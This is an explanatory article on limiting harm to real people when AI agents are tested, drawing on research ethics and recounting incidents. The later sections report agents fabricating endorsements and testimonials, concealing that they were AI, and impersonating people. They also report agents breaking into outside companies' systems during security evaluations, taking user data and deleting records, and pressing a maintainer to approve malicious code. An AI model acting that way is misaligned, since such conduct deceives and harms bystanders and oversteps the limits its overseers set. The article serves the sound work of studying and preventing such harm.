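# Avoiding harm to real customers when auditing AI agents

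## What is an audit of an AI agent, and how can it reach real customers?

An audit of an AI agent is a structured examination of the agent against stated criteria, carried out by its operator or an outside party, that produces a finding others rely on. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to produce text and to take actions through tools, such as issuing a refund or sending an email. Companies, regulators and researchers audit agents to find out whether they follow policy, keep personal data private and do their job. Because agents take actions, testing them can itself cause harm. An agent under test may refund the wrong customer, show one shopper's address to another or email people who have never heard of the company.

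The rule against unnecessary testing allows a test on real people only if it answers a question that matters and no less harmful method can answer it well enough. A test that meets this condition, known as necessity, must still reach as few people as possible and put as little as possible at risk for each of them. Any test that could affect real people, money, data or reputation must pass a decision point called the safety gate before it runs. A test that fails does not run until its designers have changed it.

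### The agent, its users and the bystanders

There is no generally accepted definition of an AI agent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) adopts the definition in an ISO/IEC standard, which covers anything automated that senses its surroundings, responds to them and works towards goals. This is broad enough to nearly include a thermostat. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for companies that deploy agents, is closer to current usage. It describes an agent as something that plans, decides and acts with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 30 widely used agents. To be included, an agent had to, among other things, have write access to a computer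 and be able to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.

Suppose an online retailer has a customer-service agent that can read orders, send email and issue refunds of up to $200. A woman who writes to it about a late parcel is a live user, which means a real person dealing with the agent for her own purposes and not as a tester. Suppose the agent then emails her order details to a stranger with a similar address. The stranger is a bystander, which means a real person or organisation that is neither a user nor a tester but is affected by what the agent does in a test. A live test is one in which the agent's actions can affect live users or bystanders, even if the test ends up harming nobody.

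### Who audits agents, and what they can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It can involve verification (confirming that a specific claim is true) and evaluation (measuring or characterising a system or the organisation behind it). The paper's proposal covers outside audits of companies that develop the most capable models, but not of companies that only deploy someone else's model, as the retailer probably does. An audit need not include a live test, since an auditor can learn a good deal from policies, logs and earlier results.

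How much an auditor sees depends on who the auditor is. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, write that an organisation's internal team has white-box access, meaning it can inspect training data and the workings of the model. That description fits a company that built its own system. A retailer that configured its agent on a vendor's platform can see its own customers' conversations but not the inside of the model, while the vendor cannot foresee every way a shop will use the product. Staufer and colleagues found this split in the business agents of the software company HubSpot, where neither side can fully see what the other contributed.

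A hired assessor usually works with grey-box access, meaning documents and a controlled opportunity to test. In one case IMDA describes, Knovel Engineering, a Singapore consultancy, tested an internal agent at the property company City Developments Limited to see whether it would give employees information beyond their access rights. Knovel used seven user accounts and four business domains. It logged into restricted accounts and asked increasingly indirect questions about other domains. For example, a user with rights only to property data asked about a hotel's fourth-quarter revenue. Knovel then compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. Because the agent was internal, no customers took part in these conversations. One weakness of hired assessors, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, is that the company under audit pays the auditor in most third-party audits of algorithms.

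Regulators use grey-box or white-box access to review documentation and logs and to check compliance. Independent researchers and civil-society groups have black-box access, which lets them question the deployed system and study its responses. Ordinary users also have black-box access, and they bring failures to light by running into them.

These differences affect safety as well as rigour. The retailer can set up a copy of its agent connected to invented orders. A university researcher without the retailer's help can only reach the version that is serving customers, so a probe that makes it act is very likely a live test. The retailer may be tempted to try out a new version on thousands of shoppers, which only it can do.

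Little of this testing is publicly documented. Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 agents and found third-party testing documented for 3 and no information about it for 23. For 25 of the agents, developers disclosed no internal safety results. The survey relied on public documents and developers' corrections, and the developers of only four agents offered substantive comments. Unpublished tests may well exist, but customers have no way of knowing whether they do.

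The auditor may also be an agent. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe assurance teams that deploy their own agents to test controls continuously. An auditing agent with an email account can trouble outsiders as easily as the agent it examines can.

### Four routes to real people

An audit reaches real customers most directly when the version under test serves live users. Companies have a reason to test this way because, as Vadlamani and colleagues argue, many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after deployment. IMDA recommends limiting exposure by releasing agents gradually, beginning for example with trained users or lower-risk systems. Singapore's Government Technology Agency did this with two coding assistants in October 2025, giving them first to its own employees and keeping them away from critical infrastructure. A shop's customers have had no such training. If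 the retailer gives a new version one chat in a hundred and that version refuses a valid refund, the shopper loses money because of a test she doesn't know about. She may also not know that she is dealing with software, since 21 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI.

An auditor who poses as a customer uses up other people's resources. Market researchers face the same problem in mystery shopping, where a trained person acts as a potential customer and reports on the service. *Guidelines for Mystery Shopping Research* (2011), from the UK's Market Research Society, asks researchers who visit a competitor to waste no more of its resources than a normal enquiry might. If the client's own staff work on commission, it suggests considering the length of the visit or compensation. *Mystery Shopping Studies* (2005),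 from ESOMAR, the world organisation for market research, tells shoppers who make a booking to cancel it as quickly as possible. Audits of AI agents can also use up resources. An auditor who orders a retailer's last pair of boots in a given size keeps them from a customer who wanted them. If the agent passes an invented complaint to a human colleague, she spends part of her shift handling it.

Even a question can burden the people who receive it. In 2021 Teixeira, Mayer and Acar, researchers at Princeton and Radboud universities, studied how websites handle requests under European and Californian privacy law. They were not auditing an AI agent, but they used an automated system to pick out contact addresses and send emails, some of which simulated enquiries from real users. The emails did not identify the sender as part of Princeton or mention research, according to MediaPost's *Princeton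 Apologizes For Controversial 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*, and their wording left some recipients worried about regulators or litigation. Jonathan Mayer, the senior researcher, apologised, ended the mailings permanently and promised a follow-up telling recipients to disregard them. The team deleted all the responses by 31 December. Although Princeton's ethics board had determined that the study was not research on human subjects, and the team explained that its focus was on websites' policies and practices, people still had to read the emails.

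Some tests read a customer's records without changing anything in her account. To judge whether the retailer's agent answers correctly, an auditor may want to compare its replies with the order records, which contain names, addresses and purchases that customers shared with the shop, not with an auditor. The agent can also spread such data further. IMDA reports a trial that Google ran with Singaporean government agencies, in which testers checked whether an agent that helps people apply for social assistance would leave irrelevant personal details out of an application. In a significant number of cases, it included them. With a real applicant's file, each of those cases could have disclosed personal data needlessly. Probes like Knovel's carry a similar risk, because a probe that succeeds against real records shows the auditor the data that the controls were meant to protect.

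The easiest route to overlook is a test that its designers believe is simulated. For example, a simulated customer (a script or AI model playing the part) complains about an invented order, and the agent sends an apology to a made-up email address that turns out to belong to somebody. Or the refund tool is still connected to the live payment system. IMDA advises companies to test in an environment that mirrors production as closely as possible, but to weigh that realism against the risk of giving agents tools that affect the real world too early. The Google trial shows why testers want realism. The team ran an agent that tests chatbots for safety against real chatbots, only some of which were in a staging environment (a separate copy for trials). This let them see how the agent coped with usage limits, slow loading and errors, which a simulation might have left out. The risk extends well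 beyond customer service, and in 2026 security evaluations of AI models harmed outside organisations in the same way.

### Why an agent that acts raises the stakes

When a chatbot that can only answer questions causes harm, it is often because a person acts on its output. Agents can cause harm directly, as Staufer and colleagues observe. If a chatbot wrongly promises a shopper $180, a member of staff still has to make the payment and may notice the mistake, but the retailer's agent makes the payment itself.

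What the agent can do with its tools also matters. IMDA separates agents that can only read a database from those that can write to it, and actions that are easy to undo from those that are not. An agent can reschedule a meeting it put on the wrong day, but it can't take back an email to an outside party. By that reasoning, the retailer's email tool is at least as worrying as its refund tool, although only the refund tool has a dollar limit. An agent that can read orders but not change them can still do harm by revealing them.

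A test can harm people, money, data and reputations. IMDA gives the example of an agent that harms people's health by getting medical appointments wrong. If the retailer's testers ran 500 scripted complaints against the live refund tool and the agent granted each one at the $200 limit, the company would pay out $100,000. The standard example for data is the coding agent of the software company Replit, which wiped a live production database (INFORMS, 2026). A test that gives an agent the same access carries the same risk, though that incident did not happen during an audit. A test can also damage the auditor's reputation as well as the customer's. Mayer had built his career on respect for users, and after the privacy emails he had to write publicly that he had fallen short of his own standard.

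An agent's speed makes all of these losses harder to contain. Staufer and colleagues found six agent platforms on which a deployed agent can start work in response to an event such as a new email and finish without human involvement. For four of the 30 products they examined, they found no documented way to stop a running agent. A tester who spots a wrong refund in the first of those 500 conversations may find that the agent has already handled the other 499.

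## What makes a test on live users unnecessary?

The rule against unnecessary testing developed in medical research in response to experiments that had badly hurt people. Computer scientists adopted it in the 2010s.

### From the Nuremberg Code to computing research

*The Nuremberg Code* (1947) came out of the trials of doctors and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Under the second of its ten points, an experiment should yield results that benefit society and are "unprocurable by other methods or means of study", and it should not be "random and unnecessary in nature". ("Random" here probably means haphazard, rather than assigned to groups by chance as in clinical trials.) Under the sixth, the risk should never exceed what the humanitarian importance of the problem warrants. An experiment has to satisfy both points, so one that promises great benefit at little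 risk still fails if the researchers could have learned the same thing another way.

The US *Belmont Report* (1979) says that committees reviewing research should determine whether it is "in fact necessary to use human subjects at all". It also says that researchers should reduce the risks to those the objective requires, often by looking carefully at alternative procedures. A complete ban on risk would not work, the report explains, because avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, and finding out may itself put people at risk.

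The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) allows research on people only if the importance of the objective outweighs the risks and burdens to them. Researchers must avoid research waste and build on the existing literature and adequate laboratory work. If conclusive proof arrives partway through, they must consider whether to change the study or stop it at once. A test can therefore become unnecessary while it is running. For example, an auditor who has watched the retailer's agent underpay a dozen refunds in the same way does not need to see it happen again.

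These codes were written with patients in mind. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) applied the Belmont principles to research on information and communication technology. The US Department of Homeland Security set up the project partly in response to ethical failures by computer security researchers, according to the textbook *Bit by Bit*. Ethics boards usually ask whether a study has human subjects. Dittrich and colleagues argue that boards should instead ask whether it could harm humans, since someone who studies only a computer system can still hurt the people who depend on it. They call for respect towards people who are not the targets of research but are affected by it. That description fits bystanders and the people who opened the Princeton privacy emails.

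Dittrich and colleagues also expect researchers to explain why their purposes require them to interact directly with the technology. They wrote for both corporate and academic researchers, but proposed no means of enforcement.

A shopper in a live test of a refund agent is in much the same position as a medical research subject, although a comparison with Nuremberg can look overblown when the likely harm is a wrong refund. The Belmont Report separates practice, which aims to help the person receiving it, from research, which aims to test a hypothesis and learn something general. The shopper came for help with a parcel, and the test puts her at risk so that someone else can learn about the agent. The report calls for reviewers to be "extraordinarily insistent" on justification when a study risks serious impairment, which suggests a lighter check for small losses that the company can reimburse.

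### Replacement, reduction and refinement

Animal research has a more practical version of the rule. In *The Principles of Humane Experimental Technique*, Russell and Burch (1959) described three ways to make experiments less cruel. Replacement means using insentient material instead of conscious animals. Reduction means using fewer animals to get the same amount of information with the same precision. Refinement means making the remaining procedures hurt less often or less badly. Tannenbaum and Bennett (2015) point out in *Russell and Burch's 3Rs Then and Now* that Russell and Burch wanted to improve the science as well as the treatment of the animals.

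For a retailer, replacement means using simulated customers or test accounts that the auditor creates and owns, with no real person's data or money. Norecopa's *The Three Rs* distinguishes total replacement, which uses no animals, from partial replacement, which still uses some. Running the agent on recorded conversations is partial replacement, because nobody receives the agent's answers but the auditor still handles real customers' words and addresses.

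Test accounts can sometimes make a better test than live customers. Assuming that live customers are always better is similar to the high-fidelity fallacy, the assumption that mammals are always the best models for humans because they resemble us more than other animals do. Balls, in *Bill Russell, Rex Burch and the Three Rs*, recalls that Russell and Burch warned against this fallacy. Suppose a new version of the retailer's agent makes a mistake only when a customer returns something she paid for partly with a gift card. If such returns come up in one conversation in a hundred, 300 live conversations will contain about three of them, while an auditor with test accounts can script 50 in an afternoon. But she has to think of gift cards first, and real customers will raise problems that nobody thought to script.

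Reduction depends on choosing tests well. Russell and Burch describe a laboratory that screened 3,500 organic compounds for action against tuberculosis, choosing them as randomly as it could. Eleven worked, but other researchers had already discovered ten of those by following leads. The laboratory did most of this work in vitro, and Russell and Burch think trial and error should be done on such replacements rather than on animals. The retailer can follow the same advice by reading its complaint logs, noticing that gift cards cause trouble, and testing gift card returns, instead of giving thousands of shoppers the new version to see what goes wrong.

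Refinement protects the customers who remain in the test. Russell and Burch classed procedures partly by the incidence and severity of the distress they cause, and noted that some leave most animals unharmed but distress a proportion that is often unpredictable. Similarly, a flaw that appears in one conversation in a hundred leaves most customers unharmed but can hurt a few. The retailer can lower the incidence by having staff approve each refund before the agent pays it, and the severity by checking every refund at the end of the day and making up any shortfall.

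Replacement is the best of these where it works. Balls quotes Russell and Burch's conclusion that replacement is always a satisfactory answer, while reduction and refinement should be used together whenever possible. But Russell and Burch did not expect replacement ever to cover all of experimental biology, and it is unlikely to cover all of auditing either.

### Three questions to ask before a live test

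A test on live users is unnecessary if its result wouldn't change a decision. If the retailer's managers will release the new version on Monday whatever happens, a live test that ends on Friday puts customers at risk for no benefit. One way to check is to write down beforehand what each result would lead to, for example that the release will wait if more than one refund in 200 is wrong. A test is also unnecessary if it only repeats what the company already knows from its complaints.

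A test on live users is unnecessary if a less harmful method can answer the question well enough for the decision at hand. For example, auditors can use test accounts to determine whether the agent refunds gift-card purchases correctly. Test accounts are much worse for finding out whether confused shoppers give up on the chat, because the person using the account isn't confused.

A test on live users is unnecessary if it exposes more people than it takes to answer the question. If 300 conversations are enough, a test of 3,000 is unnecessary, even when some live testing is justified. Exposure also includes how much each person can lose. In a test that is only about refunds, the agent doesn't need a working email tool, and without one it can't email a customer's order details to a stranger.

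### Weighing what a live test adds

A comparison makes the question about substitutes more exact. A live test is justified only if

V(live) − V(substitute) > H(live) − H(substitute)

where V is the expected value of what the auditor learns, H is the expected harm to live users and bystanders, and the substitute is the best less harmful method available. The left side is the value of the information that the live test adds, and the right side is the harm that it adds.

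Suppose the gift-card flaw costs the customer $40 each time. The retailer's agent handles 50,000 conversations a month, so releasing the new version to everyone would cost about 500 customers $40 each, or $20,000 a month in total. A live test of 300 conversations would expose about three customers to the flaw and cost them $120 in total. The chance of seeing the flaw at least once in the test is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the flaw would otherwise have gone unnoticed for a month after release, the test would save customers about $19,000 on average.

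Comparing the $120 of harm from a live test with the $19,000 it saves shows only whether the test is better than no test. If the auditor can find the same flaw with test accounts, which harms nobody, the live test is unnecessary because three customers would lose $40 each without the retailer learning anything more.

The result depends heavily on how good the substitute is. To outweigh $120 of harm, a live test has to raise the chance of catching a $20,000 flaw by just over 0.6 percentage points. If test accounts would catch it 90% of the time and the live test 95%, the live test adds about $1,000 of value, far more than the harm. Almost any doubt about the substitute can therefore seem to justify going live, so the auditor should have to say what the test accounts would miss and why, not just that real customers are more realistic. Running the substitute first also helps. If it finds the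 flaw, the retailer can fix it without a live test harming any customers. If it finds nothing, a serious flaw becomes less likely, so a live test is less likely to find one.

The same arithmetic can show that a test is too big. Going from 300 conversations to 3,000 raises the chance of finding the flaw from 95% to almost 100%, which is worth about $980. If nobody stops the test early, the larger test costs another 27 customers $40 each, or $1,080 in total, so the extra 2,700 conversations do more harm than good even if there is no substitute for them.

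Only harm that the test adds should count against it. Dittrich and colleagues want ethics boards to judge risks in light of what people already experience in normal use. If the version now serving customers has the same flaw, watching 300 of its ordinary conversations does those customers no additional harm. That would not excuse the retailer for leaving the flaw in place once it knew.

### Who bears the loss, and whether they agreed

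These dollar figures are invented, and real ones are hard to get. The Belmont commission thought that quantitative techniques would rarely be available, though it still wanted reviewers to be as systematic as they could. Nobody has a good price for a leaked address, which is a nuisance for most shoppers but could be catastrophic for a woman hiding from a violent former partner.

Adding up the money also obscures who loses it. Three customers lose $40 each so that about 500 others do not, and the retailer picked those three only because they opened a chat that day. The Belmont commission warned against selecting people because they are easily available, and Dittrich and colleagues warned against targeting a population for convenience. A test on whoever opens a chat will disproportionately affect customers who can't use the phone line, and losing $40 matters far more to some customers than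 to others. Under the WMA's rules, researchers should include especially vulnerable people only if they can't do the research with a less vulnerable group, or if excluding the especially vulnerable would worsen existing disparities.

It also matters who benefits from the test. Dittrich and colleagues weigh risks to individuals against benefits to society, not against benefits to the researcher. In the gift-card example, customers bear the risk but also stand to benefit. If the flaw made the agent pay out too much instead, most of the gain from finding it would go to the retailer, and saving the company money is a much weaker reason to put a shopper at risk.

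The formula leaves out consent, which is the first point of *The Nuremberg Code*. Russell and Burch could omit it because animals cannot give consent, but customers can. A shopper who signs up to try a new agent, knowing that it may get her refund wrong, has accepted a risk that the other shoppers never heard about. The WMA holds that the pursuit of knowledge can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual participants, so a large total benefit is not enough to justify a test. It also requires compensation for people harmed by research. The retailer should at least pay back the three customers, but doing so would not mean that they had consented to the test.

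The Belmont commission accepted that researchers may sometimes withhold part of the truth if the research truly requires it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is a plan to tell people afterwards where appropriate. Inconvenience to the researcher does not justify withholding it. Dittrich and colleagues add that it may be infeasible to find millions of people whose data crosses a network and ask for their consent. Whatever the law requires, a retailer would struggle to use that excuse, because it is already talking to each of the 300 customers and could tell them that the agent is new and offer them the old one.

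## What harm have tests of AI agents done to people outside them?

In tests in 2025 and 2026, AI agents sent false claims to charities, took user data from a company that had no part in the test, and pressured a programmer to approve harmful code. Companies publish little about tests of their own customer-service agents, so most documented cases come from public experiments and from security tests of AI models. The operators of the public experiments deliberately gave agents real inboxes or real customers, while agents in the security tests targeted people and organisations that nobody had meant to involve.

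### Unwanted emails from the AI Village

AI Village is an experiment in which AI agents pursue goals together while anyone can watch online. Sage, a US non-profit, has run it every weekday since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, an internet connection and an email account. Sage gives the agents open-ended goals instead of examining them against criteria, so this isn't strictly an audit. But it is a live test, because the agents can affect bystanders.

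AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four agents running on Claude models from the AI developer Anthropic tried to send about 300 emails over two weeks in 2025. Most of the emails contained factual errors, but only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses. For one goal, reducing global poverty as much as possible, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and the Claude agents then promoted it to NGOs. For another goal, they made a daily puzzle game and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts about it.

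Heifer International, the only charity to answer, turned the agents down twice. Agents then told other charities that Heifer had validated the tool, and one agent claimed that Heifer had adopted it. In the puzzle-game emails, agents made up teacher testimonials and player numbers. The false endorsements put both Heifer's and Sage's reputations at risk. They probably misled few people, if any, because no other charity replied.

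Sage learned something about how agents drift from the truth. For example, most of the Claude agents wrote accurate puzzle-game emails at first and began making things up after five or ten. But most of the 300 emails never arrived, and the errors in those were just as visible in the text. Although Heifer's real replies prompted the claims about the benefits tool, the puzzle-game emails became inaccurate without any reply for the agents to misread. If Sage had held the emails back, it would probably have learned almost as much about honesty, but less about whether agents can persuade strangers.

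On Christmas Day 2025, AI Village gave its agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness. One of them, running on Claude Opus 4.5, emailed a thank-you note to Rob Pike, who co-created the Go programming language. Pike wrote on social media that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. The programmer Simon Willison traced the email through the project's public logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025). He found that the same agent had recorded thanking two other well-known programmers that morning, and that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had thanked an educational non-profit. AI Village reported a total of hundreds of unsolicited emails and mentioned complaints from two more programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, in a summary quoted in It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*.

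Unlike the Princeton privacy emails, the note to Pike stated that it came from an AI system and named the project behind it. That helped people find out who was responsible, but Pike hadn't agreed to take part. Willison thought Sage's earlier post about the charity emails missed the point by focusing on mistakes. In his view, agents will obviously make mistakes, and the problem is letting them email strangers without human review.

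Adam Binksmith, who co-created AI Village, replied that the emails had probably wasted very little time, but that people had reacted worse than the team predicted. Sage told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email, and Binksmith conceded that it should probably have done so earlier, when the agents began writing to charities. By mid-2026 agents needed Sage's approval before contacting people. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that this was because the agents often overestimated how much a message would help its recipient, or didn't consider whether it would help.

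Binksmith also defended the experiment itself. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, Hawking quotes him as saying that it is valuable to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. That may well be a good reason to run the agents, but it doesn't justify delivering their emails. By the time the note reached Pike, Sage could already see that its agents interpreted kindness as writing to famous programmers.

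### Shops run by agents

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, ran a more contained test with real customers. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the customers were Anthropic employees, Andon Labs played the wholesaler, and the agent's email tool could not send real emails.

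Most of the harm fell on the operators. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave away stock and was easily talked into discounts, so the shop lost money. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone did. On the night of 31 March, Claudius started claiming to be human, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic's staff found this baffling, and the company acknowledged that such behaviour could distress an agent's customers and co-workers. The same mistakes would have been worse in a public shop, where a customer sent to the wrong account might have had nobody to ask.

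Andon Labs later opened a public shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and instructions to open a store and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes what happened to some of the people who dealt with Luna.

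Luna advertised jobs and interviewed applicants by phone, offering some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It sometimes didn't disclose that it was an AI unless someone asked. Its stated reason was that mentioning this in a job listing would confuse candidates and put good ones off. Luna withheld the fact for a business reason, because applicants might have acted on it, and that would not meet the Belmont commission's conditions for withholding information.

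The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking somebody to come in. Later, a worker lost their job after turning up late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, so for months it issued warnings and arranged training without taking contractual action. Andon Labs eventually told it to look up its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner. The case is therefore weak evidence that Luna treated the worker harshly, though a manager that kept track of its policy might have given a clearer warning earlier.

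Customers had trouble too. Two doctors who study digital psychiatry, John Torous and Jill Noorily, visited in June and tried to buy mugs. Luna was offline, and the employee on duty was not authorised to take payment. The doctors then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna, which sent payment links that didn't work and sometimes failed to reply. The mugs arrived broken. Suppliers seem to have suffered little harm. Luna tried to hire a painter based in Afghanistan to paint the storefront, and it bought 1,000 toilet bowl covers for the staff bathroom, but The Next Web mentions no supplier who lost money.

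Andon Labs did protect its workers, who had the most to lose. It formally employs all of them itself, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Petersson also said that the company would overrule an illegal or unethical decision by the AI. But guaranteed wages don't help an applicant who prepares for an interview without knowing that software will conduct it, or a customer waiting for a refund on a broken mug.

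### An invented company with a real website

Security evaluations measure how well an AI model can attack computer systems. Testers usually give the model a fictional target and switch off some of the safeguards that would stop it from helping a criminal, to see the most it can do. Because the target is fictional, nobody should get hurt.

According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, AI models attacked a real company in a handful of test runs and reached a database it was using for live operations. Irregular, which runs evaluations for AI developers, had invented a medium-sized business for the test scenario. Its engineers normally check that an invented name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but this time they missed a little-known site with the same name. The test environment was also connected to the internet. One model also ended up on a different site with a similar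 name.

Irregular estimates that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. It also says it has no evidence that a customer's systems were breached. That could falsely reassure other companies, because Irregular's customers are the AI developers whose models it tests. The company that the models attacked had never hired Irregular.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, in an attack that lasted several days. METR later examined the attack from OpenAI's premises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic, one of Irregular's customers, responded to the disclosure by searching 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Its *Investigating three real-world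 incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents. A later assessment by Anthropic (2026) added a fourth, which the first search had missed, and described the damage in more detail. All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner.

| Model under test | Runs | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into the systems of third parties |
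| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took login details and user data from a real company, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's live database |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

The Opus 4.7 case comes closest to the customer harm a retailer should worry about. The database held several hundred rows of live data, and the model downloaded user data in bulk. Anthropic doesn't say who those users were or what the records contained. They had dealt with a company that was not running a test, on a website whose only connection to AI evaluation was its name.

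In the Mythos 5 case, the harmful software stayed in a public registry for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran it belonged to security firms that install new software in isolation to check it. If so, no ordinary programmer ran it, but that was luck, since anyone could have downloaded it during that hour.

The first search found six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate is very low, but Anthropic ran so many tests that it still led to break-ins at three organisations. A retailer would have the same problem if it tested its agent with 1,000 scripted complaints every night. A fault that reached a real customer once in 20,000 conversations would then do so about once every three weeks.

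None of the organisations raised the alarm, and the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the activity. The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April, so at least one organisation went about three months without knowing it needed to repair anything. The Opus 4.6 incident took place in January but went unnoticed until August. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, notified the organisations and the registry, and began helping with repairs. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

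### Attempts to deceive real people

In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cyber evaluation 122 times across seven models. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

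In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project that the public uses. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them to run malicious code. One member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it in a secure environment built for examining such code.

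Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs. Because the runs influenced each other, these figures don't show that Mythos 5 independently attacks outsiders a fifth of the time. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Most of the actions belonged to a single sustained line of activity.

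AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Within an hour it had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. AISI then worked with the code-hosting site GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI said it had never before seen unprompted deception this severe aimed at a real person (Liu and Gold, 2026, *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*).

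AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, though it acknowledged that some actions had limited real-world effects. Its bar for harm was fairly high. A maintainer had to review a malicious change while several invented people pushed for its acceptance, and other people received dangerous files. By the standard the Princeton researchers eventually applied to their emails, these were burdens on people who had not agreed to them.

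A similar case followed in October. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported three events in which agents probed its website and impersonated staff. The events took place during an outside evaluation of AI alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend) and involved the company Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) states that the agents accessed no private data. It is one of the few accounts from an organisation that did not run or supply the test.

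### Confirmed harm, attempted harm and nuisance

The clearest confirmed harm came from the incidents that Anthropic disclosed, in which agents entered real systems, copied users' data and deleted records. The doctors' broken mugs are also confirmed harm, on a much smaller scale. The attacks in the AISI evaluation and on Epoch AI's website failed, as far as anyone has found. The AI Village emails were mostly a nuisance, although false claims about a charity's endorsement could have done more harm if another charity had relied on them.

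AISI admits that in several cases an agent came close to causing harm, and that whether it did depended on human vigilance. A tired maintainer might have approved the code. Estimates of a future test's risk based on these cases should therefore count failed attempts as well as confirmed harm, because expected harm depends on what an agent tries to do as well as on past outcomes.

Small nuisances can also add up. If each of 300 emails had reached a person and taken three minutes to read and delete, together they would have taken 15 hours of strangers' time. Nobody would notice the loss in a company's accounts, because it would be spread across hundreds of people who have no reason to discuss it with each other.

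These cases can't show how often tests harm outsiders, because they include only those that somebody noticed and chose to publish. Most of the details come from the organisations that ran or supplied the tests, which deserve credit for publishing but have reasons to present their conduct favourably. Their first accounts were sometimes incomplete or wrong. Anthropic's July report mentioned access to the company's database but not the deleted records. AI Village overstated what its agents had done. Willison quotes an earlier version of its post, which said they had sent about 300 emails, but the corrected version says they only attempted to.

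Accounts of the same event can also conflict. AISI wrote that it had not specifically told the agent to stay off the open internet. But Henrys reports in *Anthropic AI agent created fake human identities* that OpenAI said both of its model's actions used the internet in ways the prompt had forbidden. AISI may have been describing only the Mythos 5 runs, or the prompts may have differed. The discrepancy matters because a model that ignores a clear prohibition is a different problem from one that never received it. METR, an independent evaluator, has signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents, and AISI also intends to work with METR on a review.

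### Why these tests reached outsiders

In most of these cases, agents could reach outsiders because someone had given them access, deliberately or by mistake. Sage gave every agent a working email account to see how well agents handle real tasks. AISI allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It describes both allowing internet access and switching off the filters as common practice in evaluations of advanced models. In the incidents at Irregular's customers, agents had access partly because of a misunderstanding. Anthropic thought the environments were sealed and told the models so in its prompts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes access by mistake from access by design, but the distinction makes no difference to the company whose records disappeared. Project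 Vend shows that the access was not always needed, since Claudius could order stock and argue with its wholesaler through an email tool that reached nobody outside the experiment.

The testers' mistaken beliefs about what was fictional also contributed to the incidents. Irregular's engineers believed they had invented a company, and Anthropic believed its models had no way to reach a real one. It is harder to say what the models believed. In July, Anthropic argued that the models had attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of a simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later withdrew the claim about the models' beliefs, acknowledging that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote in their reasoning.

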